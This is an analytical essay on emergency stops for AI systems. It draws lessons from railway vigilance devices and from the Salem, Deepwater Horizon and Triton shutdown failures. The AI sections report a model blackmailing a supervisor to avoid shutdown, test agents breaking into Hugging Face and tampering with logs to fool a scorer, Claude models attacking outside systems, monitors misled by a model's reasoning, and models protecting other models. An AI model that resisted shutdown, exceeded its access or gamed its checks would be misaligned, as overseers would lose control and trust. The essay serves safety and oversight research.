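Two AI judges rated how likely each transcript was to come from a test, on a scale from 0 to 1. The developer sessions averaged 0.79, close to the 0.81 for transcripts of real use, while the other two collections averaged 0.95 or more. Models still failed to comply in the developer sessions, where Qwen ignored 18 per cent of the plainest requests. Play-acting therefore doesn't seem to fully explain the failures, although the collections also differed in other ways.

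Biyani and colleagues point out that a model which manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would get a perfect score on their test. The test also relies on the model to stop itself. A breaker doesn't need the model's agreement, so a 12 per cent refusal rate would not affect it unless the model could also reach the breaker, its controls or its operators. *The Law of Stop* makes the related point that a model's output has no effect until the software around it carries it out. Operators can therefore limit resistance by limiting what that software is allowed to do.

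### Company tests that models recognise

AI companies test their models before release and publish the results in documents called system cards. Thorstad recounts one of the best-known tests, from the 2025 system card for Anthropic's Claude 4. The model read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It tried to blackmail the supervisor into cancelling the shutdown.

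According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic has since traced this behaviour to online text that portrays AI as evil and keen to survive, and says newer models no longer behave this way. If that explanation is right, the model was reproducing a familiar kind of story, but a blackmail threat copied from fiction could work just as well on a real supervisor.

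Good results on such tests have become hard to interpret, because a model that recognises a shutdown test may behave differently when the shutdown is real. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic declined to publish full results for similar scenarios. The model had often remarked that it was in a test, and Anthropic assumed that it also recognised the test when it didn't say so.

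By 2026, Anthropic's system cards had described some reckless behaviour by its models, such as an early Claude Mythos model searching for other users' credentials. But Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour as serious as its models later showed on real systems.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and use software flaws. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI, no model has solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. The agents began exchanging notes on an unauthorised message board, where 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed came from those 198. They broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers and ran their own commands on 41 of its servers.

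OpenAI (2026) describes the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test, which fits the pursuit of a task much better than self-preservation. Instructions made a large difference here too. OpenAI later found that agents were more than 100 times less likely to attack its infrastructure when it gave them the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products.

The dates show where the time went.

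| Date in 2026 | Event | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | After an alert, on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | Decide |
| 5 July | Staff take a compromised service offline; tests resume on 7 July | Cut off |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | Detect (missed) |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Detect (missed) |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool raises another alert | Detect |
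| 20 July | OpenAI stops the tests | Cut off |
| 23 July | Staff report that everything using this family of models is off | Confirm |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down another version from the same family | Confirm |

The first alert came two weeks before the break-in, and staff could already stop the test. They stopped part of the system on 5 July, but OpenAI's incident leaders didn't yet know about the message board when the tests resumed. Even a perfect circuit breaker would not have prevented the break-in if people had switched the power back on before they understood the problem.

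Staff also wrongly reported on 23 July that the whole family of models was off. They had overlooked a version that few people used, and it took six more days to find. Stopping the agents did not undo their work. On 19 July, agents running on a different model came across material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to an internal service.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents could also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI's monitoring still raised the alert on 19 July, but a more careful intruder with the same access might have tried to prevent it.

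*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an outside inquiry by the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents spent days trying to make the test's automatic scorer accept false answers, in part by tampering with logs. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw changed the logs that its graders and monitors used. Redwood Research says the inquiry did not cover the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure or the company's response, so the inquiry can't show how well the shutdown went.

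No AI system is known to have defeated a hardware cut-off in this or any other incident in 2026. The measures OpenAI describes, such as stopping workloads and locking away model files, didn't test a power switch. Cutting the power to OpenAI's servers during the break-in would have stopped the models, but not the programs their agents had placed on other companies' machines. Those programs would probably have done little without the agents to direct them, but someone would still have had to find and remove them.

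OpenAI is building tools to halt tests across the company by task or type of agent. It is also working on a system that ends a test automatically if the staff it alerts don't respond quickly. Like a dead man's switch, this system wouldn't need a person to decide to stop the test, but it would still depend on an alert and on software that the agents can't alter.

### Claude models on real outside systems

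Anthropic's September 2026 report covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The incidents involved seven test runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online.

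Detection was again the weakest step. Anthropic found three of the incidents in July by searching about 141,000 test records. That search missed the fourth, which happened in January and was found only in August. The company then searched 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Staff learned of the incidents afterwards, so nobody tried to stop the models during the attacks. The incidents therefore can't show whether the models would have resisted.

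Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence or evade oversight, no cooperation between agents, and no goal beyond the assigned task. It was most worried by Claude Mythos 5, which kept writing that it was in a simulation despite good evidence that it wasn't. When researchers reran parts of the episode with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model usually carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A model's claim that it is in a test is therefore a poor guide to what it would do outside one.

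In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so their rate on real systems could be lower.

The same false reasoning could mislead an AI monitor. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the stakes as unreal. Anthropic's newer live monitors reliably caught such behaviour. An authority that relied on a weaker monitor would have kept renewing the chips' usage licences throughout the attack.

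AI monitors might also protect the models they watch. Fortune (2026) describes a University of California study in which AI models acted to preserve other models, and did so more often when they knew other models existed. The researchers suggest that the models may be copying human loyalty or have a general aversion to harming other agents. Either explanation would be a reason not to let one AI system decide alone whether to shut down another.

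In one of the four incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but the test gave it no working way to stop, and it went on to break into outside systems. This reverses the usual concern that an AI will resist shutdown. *Shutdown-seeking AI* recommends putting the off switch within the machine's reach, and for this model a command that ended the test might have been enough. Such a command would be safe to provide as long as it could only stop the machine and could not cancel a stop that someone else had ordered.

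## The record of railway vigilance devices

For decades, railways have fitted trains with devices that apply the brakes unless the driver keeps giving signs of being awake. Most proposed off-switches for AI chips rely on the same principle, since somebody has to keep renewing a licence. Investigators have examined the railway devices after many accidents and often found that they were working when the train crashed.

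### From a held pedal to a timed alarm

The oldest design is a dead man's handle or pedal, meant to stop the train if the driver collapses or leaves the controls. Sydney's Tangara trains had both, according to *Waterfall*, the NSW Ministry of Transport's official report on a fatal accident in 2003. The driver could either twist the handle or keep the pedal in its middle position. Pressing the pedal too hard or too lightly cut the power and applied the emergency brakes.

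A stick or a heavy bag can hold down a pedal in place of a driver, so railways added timed vigilance devices. On coal locomotives in New South Wales in the 1990s, someone had to press a button at least once every 60 seconds. If nobody did, a light flashed. A bell also sounded 17 seconds later, and the brakes came on after another 17 seconds. The whole cycle took 94 seconds, enough time for a train at 63 km/h to travel about 1.6 kilometres.

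British main-line trains combine the two designs, requiring the driver to release the pedal and press it again. Mok (2024), in *System Analysis on Driver Monitoring System for Mainline Railway*, puts the longest delay before braking at 65 seconds. At 125 miles per hour, a train covers 3.6 kilometres in that time.

Pressing a button every minute distracts the driver, so newer devices accept other actions as signs of alertness. One type used in New Zealand shows a light after 50 seconds, sounds a whistle 10 seconds later, and brakes after another 10 seconds. The timer restarts whenever the driver presses the button, changes the throttle or air brake, or sounds the locomotive's whistle. Some devices adjust the interval to the train's speed.

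All these designs detect a missing or unconscious driver better than an inattentive one, and inattention is much more common. Mok cites British figures for trains that passed a red signal without permission. Problems with alertness and attention accounted for 49 per cent of these events, and sleeping or incapacitated drivers for another 4 per cent.

### Drivers who kept the pedal down

On 31 January 2003, a Tangara train left Waterfall station, south of Sydney, and accelerated at full power until it overturned on a bend at about 117 km/h. The driver and six passengers died. Investigators concluded that the driver had very probably been incapacitated, possibly by a heart condition, and that the weight of his legs had kept the deadman pedal in position. The pedal passed its tests after the accident.

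To find out whether this was possible, the investigators recruited three police volunteers of the driver's height and weight and had them feign incapacity in a train simulator. When a volunteer had both feet forward on the pedal, the weight of their legs kept the brakes from coming on. One foot was enough if their legs were crossed. The investigators repeated some of the scenarios on a moving train and got similar results. Three volunteers were enough to show that this could happen, but too few to estimate how often it would.

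The railway had known about the problem since November 1988, more than 14 years before the Waterfall accident, when one of its instructors reported that the weight of his legs would hold the pedal. The manufacturer replied in 1991 that this would happen only if a driver weighed more than 115 kilograms, and the driver in the accident weighed about 118.

Routine tests could not have revealed the flaw. Drivers checked the pedal daily, and every 90 days an engineer pressed it until an indicator light came on, but nobody measured how little force would keep the pedal set. After the accident, investigators found that setting it took 84 to 96 newtons, but it then stayed set until the force fell to between 39 and 54 newtons, roughly the weight of a four- or five-kilogram bag. Proof tests check whether a device meets its specification, so they can miss a flaw in the specification itself.

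Some drivers had also defeated the pedal on purpose. Investigators inspected a random sample of 29 cars, and every car had marks that matched a wooden flagstick wedged under the desk. Maintenance staff may have made some of the marks, but the report considers drivers the more likely cause. It found no evidence that the driver at Waterfall had wedged the pedal.

Tangara trains had no vigilance device. About 70 seconds passed between the driver's last probable action and the overturning, so a device with the coal locomotives' 94-second cycle might have acted too late. A study for the official inquiry found that the faster type already fitted to some other trains in the state would have prevented the accident.

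The second safeguard was the guard at the back of the train, who could have applied the emergency brakes. The guard did not realise anything was wrong until the train failed to brake at the usual place. The railway had not trained guards to recognise a speeding train, and some junior guards were reluctant to challenge a driver.

In November 2016, a tram in Croydon, south London, entered a bend with a 20 km/h limit at 73 km/h and overturned. Seven passengers died and 61 were injured. *Overturning of a tram at Sandilands junction, Croydon*, by the UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, concluded that the driver had probably lost awareness for a time on a stretch with little to do, possibly because of a microsleep, a brief involuntary lapse into sleep.

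The driver had kept pressing down on the tram's controller, so the dead man's device didn't apply the brakes. People can lose awareness and still press a control, so this is more a limit of dead man's devices in general than the inherent design defect Mok calls it. RAIB noted that the tram, like most trams and trains in the world, had nothing that could reliably detect a driver's loss of awareness.

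### Pressing the button on the way to a collision

A timed device would have had a better chance at Waterfall, but the collision at Beresfield, New South Wales, on 23 October 1997 shows the main weakness of such devices. A loaded coal train with a two-person crew passed a yellow signal, then a red one, and ran into the back of a stationary train. The New South Wales Department of Transport's *Coal Train Collision, Beresfield NSW* reconstructed the last two minutes from locomotive data.

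| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:30:15 | The train passes the yellow signal |
| 06:30:54 | The crew press the vigilance button |
| 06:31:20 | The crew press it again |
| 06:31:46 | The train passes the red signal at 63 km/h |
| 06:32:02 | Emergency braking begins |
| 06:32:25 | The train hits the one ahead at 50 km/h |

The second press came 26 seconds after the first, long before the warning light was due, so whoever pressed the button was probably acting out of habit. The press also reset the timer. If the crew had done nothing more, the light would have come on only a few seconds before the collision.

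The device was working properly, and the investigators blamed fatigue and inadequate protection against human error. The train had no system to warn the crew that they had passed a red signal or to stop the train if they did. According to the railway's braking figures, the train needed 579 metres to stop from that speed, and the collision happened 678 metres beyond the signal. Automatic braking at the red signal should have stopped the train about 100 metres before the collision point.

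Haworth, Regan and Larsson (2000), in *The effectiveness of driver vigilance control systems on locomotives*, examined the system used on similar locomotives after the collision. They concluded that crews could operate it largely without conscious attention. They also found problems with the position and colour of the lights and with the sounds. They said their proposed improvements would reduce the chance of a similar accident but not eliminate it. They had to work within the state's view that automatic collision prevention was not feasible across its network.

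Investigations have found drivers responding to vigilance devices without thinking on more than one design. In one case in the United States, a driver pressed and released the pedal while asleep. A case study of a single design can't show how often this happens.

### Alarms that woke the driver just enough

The clearest record of automatic responding comes from a freight train near Seddon, New Zealand, on 12 May 2007. The driver had permission to go only as far as Seddon, where he was supposed to stop and ask for permission to continue. At about 4 a.m. he waved to the driver of a waiting train and carried on for 15 kilometres. He remembered nothing of the next 28 minutes, until a controller called him on the radio.

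The New Zealand Transport Accident Investigation Commission's *express freight Train 720, track warrant overrun at Seddon* found that the vigilance device's whistle had sounded six times before Seddon and once or twice afterwards. The driver silenced it within seconds every time, so the device never applied the brakes. A sleep researcher concluded that the driver had been extremely sleepy, probably with repeated microsleeps. Doctors later diagnosed him with mild sleep apnoea, which interrupts breathing and reduces sleep quality.

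He nevertheless drove well, keeping to suitable speeds through many sharp bends. Each change of throttle or air brake reset the timer, so his driving counted as evidence that he was alert. The commission suggests that he could still handle the controls while no longer keeping track of where he was or what he had to do next. The device could not check whether he was keeping track of these things.

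The other driver had noticed that the train wasn't slowing down, but he assumed there was an explanation and didn't radio to ask, which would have meant challenging his own team leader.

A fatal collision at Jumperkine, Western Australia, in December 2019 followed the same pattern. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Collision between freight trains 7MP5 and 2K66, at Jumperkine, Western Australia* (2024) found that the driver had passed 33 green signals in a row over more than two hours. The next two signals were yellow and red, and the driver passed both without slowing down, probably because of fatigue.

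The locomotive showed a light after 40 seconds without any action by the driver and sounded an alarm 10 seconds later. The driver kept responding, but more slowly during the last 35 minutes. The locomotive recorded these delays, but nobody was monitoring them. An alarm went off in the control centre when the train passed the red signal, but the controller probably didn't start calling the driver until about 42 seconds later, five seconds before the collision.

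A vigilance device can act too late to catch a short lapse, even if the driver doesn't respond to it at all. Rail Engineer describes a train that hit the buffers at London's King's Cross station after the driver briefly closed her eyes. Nine seconds passed between her first, short use of the brakes and the emergency braking, far less than any of these timers allows. After a head-on collision at Middleton, New Zealand, in 2000, TAIC had already questioned whether vigilance devices could overcome short lapses in time.

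Impaired people can also be active. Near Wainwright, Canada, in August 2023, an experienced engineer was supervising a trainee when his mental abilities declined sharply, possibly because of low blood sugar. *Main-track collision and derailment*, by Canada's Transportation Safety Board, reports that he talked, stood up and applied the brakes three times, but too gently. The trainee repeatedly urged him to make an emergency stop and finally did it himself, too late to avoid hitting another train. A timer like the one at Seddon would have counted the engineer's braking as proof that he was fit to drive.

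### Protection that was switched off or broken

Some trains have run without working protection. Mok recounts that in August 2013, two coal-train drivers in Australia's Hunter Valley disabled the vigilance device and read a newspaper while driving.

Official policy can also allow staff to disable a device. At Southall, west London, in September 1997, a high-speed train passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing seven people. The train had a warning system that sounds a horn at yellow and red signals and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't acknowledge it. Staff had switched it off because of a fault, and the rules allowed the train to stay in service. The driver missed the yellow signals and braked too late for the red. The train also had a more advanced system that could have stopped it automatically, but that was switched off too.

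A fault can have the same effect without anyone knowing. At Pongakawa, New Zealand, in February 2017, a driver who was probably having microsleeps passed the stop boards protecting a bridge where three workers were about to remove a support. The locomotive had a satellite-based system that should have braked at the boards, according to TAIC's *Signal Passed at Danger 'A' at compulsory stop boards protected worksite* (2018). The system had been sending error messages for three weeks, but nobody was monitoring the database for them. The driver noticed a maintenance vehicle and slowed down, and no one was hurt.

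| Event | Protection on the train | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Beresfield, 1997 | Timed button | Working |
| Southall, 1997 | Warning system and automatic braking | Both switched off |
| Waterfall, 2003 | Held pedal or handle | Working; no timed device |
| Seddon, 2007 | Timer reset by driving | Working |
| Hunter Valley, 2013 | Vigilance device | Disabled by the drivers |
| Croydon, 2016 | Held controller | Working, and not disabled |
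| Pongakawa, 2017 | Automatic braking at worksites | Broken for weeks |
| Jumperkine, 2019 | Timer reset by driving | Working |

Better maintenance would have made little difference in the five cases where the device worked. The devices had no fault, so their probability of failure on demand would have looked very low. They still failed because they measured a grip or a press, which a driver can supply without paying attention.

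### The accidents that didn't happen

Accident reports make vigilance devices look worse than they are. If 100 drivers collapsed and the device stopped 99 of the trains safely, investigators would mostly hear about the one failure. None of these reports includes a count of the trains they have stopped. In New Zealand, the device sends a radio alarm to the control centre whenever it applies the brakes, so a rail operator could count those stops. The operator would still have to separate the drivers who were in trouble from those who were slow to press the button.

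Auckland's commuter trains have automatic protection, which responds to the signal instead of the driver. They passed red signals 0.77 times per million kilometres in 2024. TAIC's *Freight train MR1 Signal passed at danger and near miss with HRV* (2026) reports a rate of 3.2 in 2025 for trains run by KiwiRail, the national operator. The comparison is rough, because commuter trains in one city differ from trains on a national network in many other ways. But a lower rate with automatic protection is what one would expect, and the commission lists vigilance devices among the controls that depend largely on human performance.

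The same report describes a freight driver who sent a text message while driving in August 2024 and later passed two red signals. The commission is virtually certain that automatic protection would have stopped the train from passing the second signal into the next section of track.

### Attempts to build a better device

One improvement is to look for a pattern in the driver's responses. In 2001, TAIC recommended that the New Zealand operator change its vigilance system to deal better with microsleeps. The operator accepted the recommendation, tried four alternatives between November 2003 and February 2004, and surveyed its drivers, but it had not changed the system by the time of the Seddon incident. Many locomotives had a programmable recorder by then. Its manufacturer estimated that the recorder could alert the control centre as soon as the whistle sounded in the cab, for about $100 per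 locomotive.

In 2008 the operator said that a rule it had drafted, based on how often drivers let the alarm reach the whistle, would have missed at least one fatigue incident. A stricter rule could stop trains whose drivers were simply busy with other tasks. This is the usual trade-off between missed stops and spurious trips, but it is harder to manage here because a tired driver and a busy one can produce similar data.

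Cameras come closer to measuring attention. After the Croydon crash, the tram operator installed a device that tracks drivers' eyelids and head movements, and sounds an alarm and shakes the seat if it detects fatigue or distraction. The drivers' union called strikes over the device's infra-red light, which members blamed for headaches and blurred vision, but the strikes never took place. London's transport authority said the light was less than 2 per cent of the level in normal sunlight. Car makers use similar monitors.

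Mok calculates that a camera-based design could detect a sleeping driver in 2 seconds instead of 65. On a 125-mile-per-hour train, that would cut the distance travelled before detection from 3.6 kilometres to about 110 metres. The figure comes from analysing the design, not from a trial with drivers, so it doesn't show how many lapses the cameras would miss or how many false alarms they would raise. Open eyes also don't guarantee attention. Mok leaves out "highway hypnosis" because only brain activity reveals it. In this state, a driver on a familiar route has no memory of part of the journey.

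RAIB's first recommendation after the Croydon tram crash was technology that intervenes when a tram approaches a hazard too fast. Such a system measures the dangerous condition directly, so it doesn't need to detect whether the driver is awake.

### What renewal would prove about an AI system

Expiring licences would reliably stop AI chips if people stopped renewing the licences, but the railway record gives much less reason to expect that someone would check the AI system's safety before each renewal.

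Suppose a reviewer is asked to renew a data centre's licence once an hour, and one renewal in 10,000 should be refused. The reviewer would need to refuse about once every 14 months. Approving every renewal without looking would be right 99.99 per cent of the time, and the reviewer would have less reason to stay alert than the driver at Jumperkine had after 33 green signals.

Shorter licences would make this worse. With the one-minute renewals that Nitzberg described, software would have to send the 1,440 messages a day. If it approved renewals by default, the AI system could keep running without a person checking it, just as a flagstick wedged under a Tangara driver's desk could hold down the pedal without the driver's foot.

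Operators could proof-test reviewers' attention by occasionally giving them a made-up case that they ought to refuse. The results would be imprecise, since a reviewer who caught all 52 cases in a year of weekly tests might still miss about 6 per cent in the long run. Operators could also watch how reviewers behave between tests. The driver's slowing responses at Jumperkine were a warning sign, and a reviewer approving long reports in a few seconds would be another. A second reviewer would help only if they felt free to overrule the first, which the guard at Waterfall and the waiting driver at Seddon apparently did not.

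The larger lesson from railways is to measure the danger directly where possible. A track circuit electrically detects a train on the line ahead, whatever the driver believes. Some limits on AI systems could work the same way. A chip could stop after a fixed amount of computing, or a network device could cut the power when it detected a connection to a forbidden address. But no instrument can detect that an AI system intends to deceive its operators, so a reviewer or a monitoring program would have to judge that from indirect evidence. Monitoring programs don't get tired, but a model's reasoning can mislead them, as it misled some of the monitors Anthropic tested on the Mythos 5 incident.

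Railway experience doesn't show how well human control works when the controlled system can influence the person in charge, because trains and signals can't exploit a driver's inattention or deceive the driver. A capable AI system might learn which reviewers approve quickly and act during their shifts, or first produce months of harmless reports so that reviewers stop reading them closely. Operators could hide the reviewers' names and working hours from the system, but the reviewers would still be judging it partly on information it had selected.

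## Accident investigations of standby shutdown systems

An emergency stop for an AI system would probably resemble the breakers that shut down a nuclear reactor or the rams that seal a leaking oil well, which may wait years for a real emergency. Railway vigilance devices, by contrast, operate on every journey, so drivers have many chances to notice a fault. In three well-documented cases, staff did not know that standby shutdown equipment was faulty or under attack. Reactor records also show how often such equipment works.

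### The trip breakers at Salem

Salem Unit 1, a nuclear reactor in New Jersey, had two circuit breakers in series. The current through them held the control rods above the core, so if either breaker opened, the rods would drop in and stop the reaction. Each breaker had two devices that could open it. The undervoltage attachment was fail-safe because it opened the breaker if its own power failed, while the shunt trip needed power to work. The automatic shutdown signal operated only the undervoltage attachments, but the operators' manual control also used the shunt trips.

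On 22 February 1983, during a routine start-up at 20 per cent power, the water in a steam generator fell too low and the protection system signalled for a shutdown, but neither breaker opened. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about three seconds later. *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, an analysis by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reports that investigators looked into why someone had used the manual control but did not notice that both breakers had failed. The plant started up again. Three days later, at 12 per cent power, both breakers failed in the same way, and this time the manual shutdown came after about 30 seconds.

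The operator's quick reaction on the first day had hidden the fault, because the reactor did shut down. To confirm that a shutdown mechanism works, staff have to check both that the machine stopped and which device stopped it. The same applies when an AI developer's automatic stop fails and someone ends the run by hand, as happened at OpenAI in September 2026.

By luck, the Salem reactor was at low power and the operators were already at the right control panel. NRC's *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Anticipated Transient Without Scram Rule* (2003) cites calculations that if a shutdown fails and nobody acts, the pressure in a Westinghouse reactor like Salem's would pass the design limit in about 100 seconds. In one other make, it would take 47 seconds.

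The NRC blamed wear caused by improper maintenance of the undervoltage attachments. Nobody established when the attachments had become too worn to work, but there had been warnings. *Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01*, a later review, notes that other plants had already reported failures of one breaker in a pair of the same type. In each case the second breaker had worked, so the fault caused no harm and was easy to treat as a minor repair. PSE&G, Salem's owner, acknowledged some doubt about whether the plant's breakers even counted as safety equipment.

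The NRC shared the findings from Salem more quickly. Less than a month after the second failure, Eisenhut (1983), in *Transmittal of NUREG-0977 Relative to the ATWS Events at Salem Generating Station*, told every US plant with a similar type of reactor to use them in staff training.

### Adding a second kind of shutdown

Regulators had worried about this kind of failure since the mid-1960s. Lochbaum (2018), in *Anticipated Transient Without Scram*, describes a decade of studies and counter-studies in which the nuclear industry resisted new requirements. (A "scram" is a rapid reactor shutdown.) A shutdown failed at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in June 1980, and another later failed at Salem. Even so, the most common comment on the NRC's proposed rule was that no rule was needed, according to Minogue's *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 Related to Anticipated Transients Without Scram* (1983).

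The NRC adopted the rule in 1984. It required diverse equipment, which works differently from the main shutdown system and so is less likely to share its faults. Two makes of reactor had to have a second, independent shutdown system. Boiling-water reactors, the type at Browns Ferry, needed a separate way to insert the control rods. Westinghouse reactors, the make that had failed at Salem, could better withstand the rise in pressure after a failed shutdown, so they needed only separate equipment to limit the damage, not a second shutdown system.

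The NRC instead required a cheaper change, which was to have the automatic signal operate the shunt trips too, so that each breaker had two different ways to open in an emergency. Some plants were slow to make the change, and NRC's *Closeout of IE Bulletin 85-02* records that in November 1985 the agency was still questioning the reliability of the same type of breaker at those plants.

One of the NRC's advisers asked in June 1983 how a second shutdown system would solve a problem caused by poor maintenance and poor management. A second system can still help if the two wear out in different ways, so that the same neglect doesn't disable both at once. At Salem the shunt trips worked on both days, although the same organisation was responsible for them.

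The rule cost the industry about $166 million, less than half of the $354 million the NRC had expected. Most of the difference came from spurious trips. The NRC had expected unneeded shutdowns caused by the new equipment to cost $212 million, but they cost about $24 million. The industry had therefore resisted the rule partly because of a cost that turned out to be much smaller than predicted.

Plants also reduced how often they needed the equipment. Automatic shutdowns fell from about four per reactor per year in 1983 to one every two years by the late 1990s. The NRC concluded that this reduced the risk more than the new equipment for limiting damage did. An AI developer could similarly give its agents fewer opportunities to cause an emergency, for example by keeping risky tests off the internet.

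NRC inspections at eight sites in 1998 found that some breaker maintenance programmes still needed attention. Plants had also begun to leave fuel in the reactor for longer to get more out of it. This distorted some of the fuel, so control rods, which shut the reactor down, dropped slowly or stopped partway. Nobody had considered this fault when the NRC wrote the rule.

### Two faults that cancelled out on the Deepwater Horizon

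On 20 April 2010, oil and gas from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and exploded, killing 11 people. The last defence was the blowout preventer, a stack of valves and rams on the seabed. It included a blind shear ram, which had blades to cut through the drill pipe and seal the well.

The preventer had a dead man's switch to close this ram if the rig could no longer control it. The switch acted only after the preventer had lost power and signals from the rig, contact between its two control pods, and hydraulic pressure. Requiring all three losses made spurious trips less likely, but it also meant the switch would normally act only after something had gone badly wrong.

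There was plenty of redundancy. Each pod had two computers, and any one of the four could close the ram by itself. The valve that started the process had two electric coils, either of which could open it. U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) identifies three faults in this equipment:

- Faulty wiring in the blue pod had drained its main battery, so the pod could not work at all.
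- In the yellow pod, someone had wired the critical valve wrongly. When both coils had power, they pulled against each other and the valve stayed shut.
- A smaller battery in the yellow pod had also run down, which probably left one of the two coils without power.

The third fault cancelled out the second, because with one coil dead, the other could open the valve unopposed. The board therefore thinks the dead man's switch did work on the night of the explosion, through one computer out of four. If a technician had replaced the small battery without checking the wiring, this last route would probably have failed too.

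The well still didn't seal, because the pipe had buckled and was off-centre, so the blades cut only part of it. The board thinks the crew had caused the buckling a few minutes earlier, when they closed a different ram and briefly stopped the flow. That was reasonable, but it created a large pressure difference between the inside and outside of the pipe. When the blades punctured the pipe, the oil began to flow again.

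Until the day of the accident, the crew had also used thicker pipe than the manufacturer said the preventer's ram could cut. The ram had cut pipe of that size once, in 2003, but one success doesn't show that it would do so reliably.

### Why the official reports differ

Investigators examined the blowout preventer itself and still disagreed about whether its dead man's switch had worked. Earlier reports left open the possibility that the ram didn't close until 22 April, when a remotely operated vehicle triggered it. Transocean, the rig's owner, argued that the blue control pod had worked on the day of the accident and that its battery had run down afterwards. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board rejects this but says it can't completely rule out some of the other explanations.

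Part of the confusion came from the test equipment. In the first round of tests, investigators used a switch to power either one coil or both, but later tests showed that they had its two settings reversed. Some earlier reports had therefore concluded that the miswired valve could open with both coils powered, when it had almost always stayed shut.

The preventer also passed a test because of a fault. Investigators ran the yellow pod's emergency sequence three times, and the ram closed each time, though late on the first run. According to the board, the small battery died during that run, which freed the valve and let the system work without delay from then on.

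Nobody knows how long the wiring faults had existed. The manufacturer's factory tests would have caught them, so they probably arose later. Emails suggest that staff had rebuilt the valve on the rig, but Transocean couldn't find records of any test afterwards. Transocean's instructions called for testing the valve with both coils powered together, which would have exposed the faults in minutes.

### Intruders in a plant's safety system

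Nobody was trying to prevent the shutdown at Salem or on the Deepwater Horizon. In 2017, however, intruders put malware, later named Triton, into the controllers of the emergency shutdown system at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) describes Triton as an attempt to disable the safety system by changing the controllers' built-in programs.

In August 2017 a check on the controllers' code failed, and the system shut the plant down safely, as a fail-safe system should. The investigation that followed found the intruders' software. According to a press article reposted by InfoSec News, a flaw in that software had given the intruders away. The fail-safe design limited the damage from this flaw, but the case doesn't show that it would have stopped intruders whose software worked as intended.

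The August event was the second warning. The safety system had already shut the plant down in June. Staff blamed a mechanical glitch and restarted the plant, much as staff at Salem had found an ordinary explanation for the first event there. The intruders' software stayed in place for about two more months. The June trip was the only sign of an attack, but operators usually see a spurious trip as a nuisance.

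The controllers had a physical defence, a key switch on the front, but it was not in use. Engineers turn the switch to "program" when they need to change the settings. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* reports that the switch was in this position during the attack, and that the safety system was connected to the plant's operations network, against recommended practice. The manufacturer afterwards advised customers to isolate the safety network, turn the key back after use, and lock it away. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security added that operators' screens should show an alarm whenever the switch is in the program position.

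Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?* describes a sophisticated and prolonged attack, and warns that something similar could happen to other manufacturers' equipment. The attack is the closest public case to an AI system interfering with its own shutdown mechanism, although the intruders were people. It shows that a hardware lock gives no protection while it is open, and that people may leave it open because closing it is one more job to remember.

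The table compares the three cases.

| | Salem, 1983 | Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | Triton, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden fault | Worn trip attachments on both breakers | Wrong wiring and flat batteries in both pods | Hostile software in the safety controllers |
| How long it had existed | Unknown; at least three days | Unknown; since before the preventer went to the well | At least two months |
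| First warning | A failed shutdown that staff misread | None that anyone recorded | A shutdown that staff misread |
| What revealed it | A second failed shutdown | Tests after the accident | A second unexplained shutdown |
| Main remedy | A second way to open each breaker, and better maintenance | Required dead man's switches and tests of them | Isolated networks, locked keys and alarms |

### What proof tests find and miss

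A proof test can find a dead battery only if the test draws current from it. The yellow pod's small battery could recover its voltage when idle, and investigators did not confirm that it had failed until they tested it under its normal load. A data centre could likewise miss a weak battery in a breaker's control circuit if it tested the battery without a load.

A test can also find a stuck breaker, if it triggers the breaker the same way a real emergency would. Opening Salem's breakers with the shunt trips would have shown that the breakers could open, but not that the undervoltage attachments could open them. The Deepwater Horizon's crew tested the blind shear ram every week with a low-pressure command meant for a well with no pipe in it. The emergency command used a different valve, the miswired one. At the time, neither US rules nor industry guidance required tests of the dead man's switch.

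US regulators now require those tests, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found in 2014 that the usual method was still inadequate. That method cuts the power and hydraulic supply to the whole preventer and checks whether the ram closes. The preventer passes if any one of its four computers works. If each computer independently has a 10 per cent chance of a hidden fault, there is about a 34 per cent chance that at least one is faulty, but the preventer fails the test only when all four are, which happens one time in 10,000. The manufacturer's factory procedure tests each computer separately and removes the power and hydraulic pressure in both orders. It would have caught the blue pod's wiring fault because the pod would have acted too soon.

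Redundant breakers in a data centre need the same treatment. If either of two breakers can cut the power, a test that opens both together can pass even if one is stuck. Staff would have to open each breaker separately, through every route the stop signal might take, and then test the complete system from alarm to loss of power.

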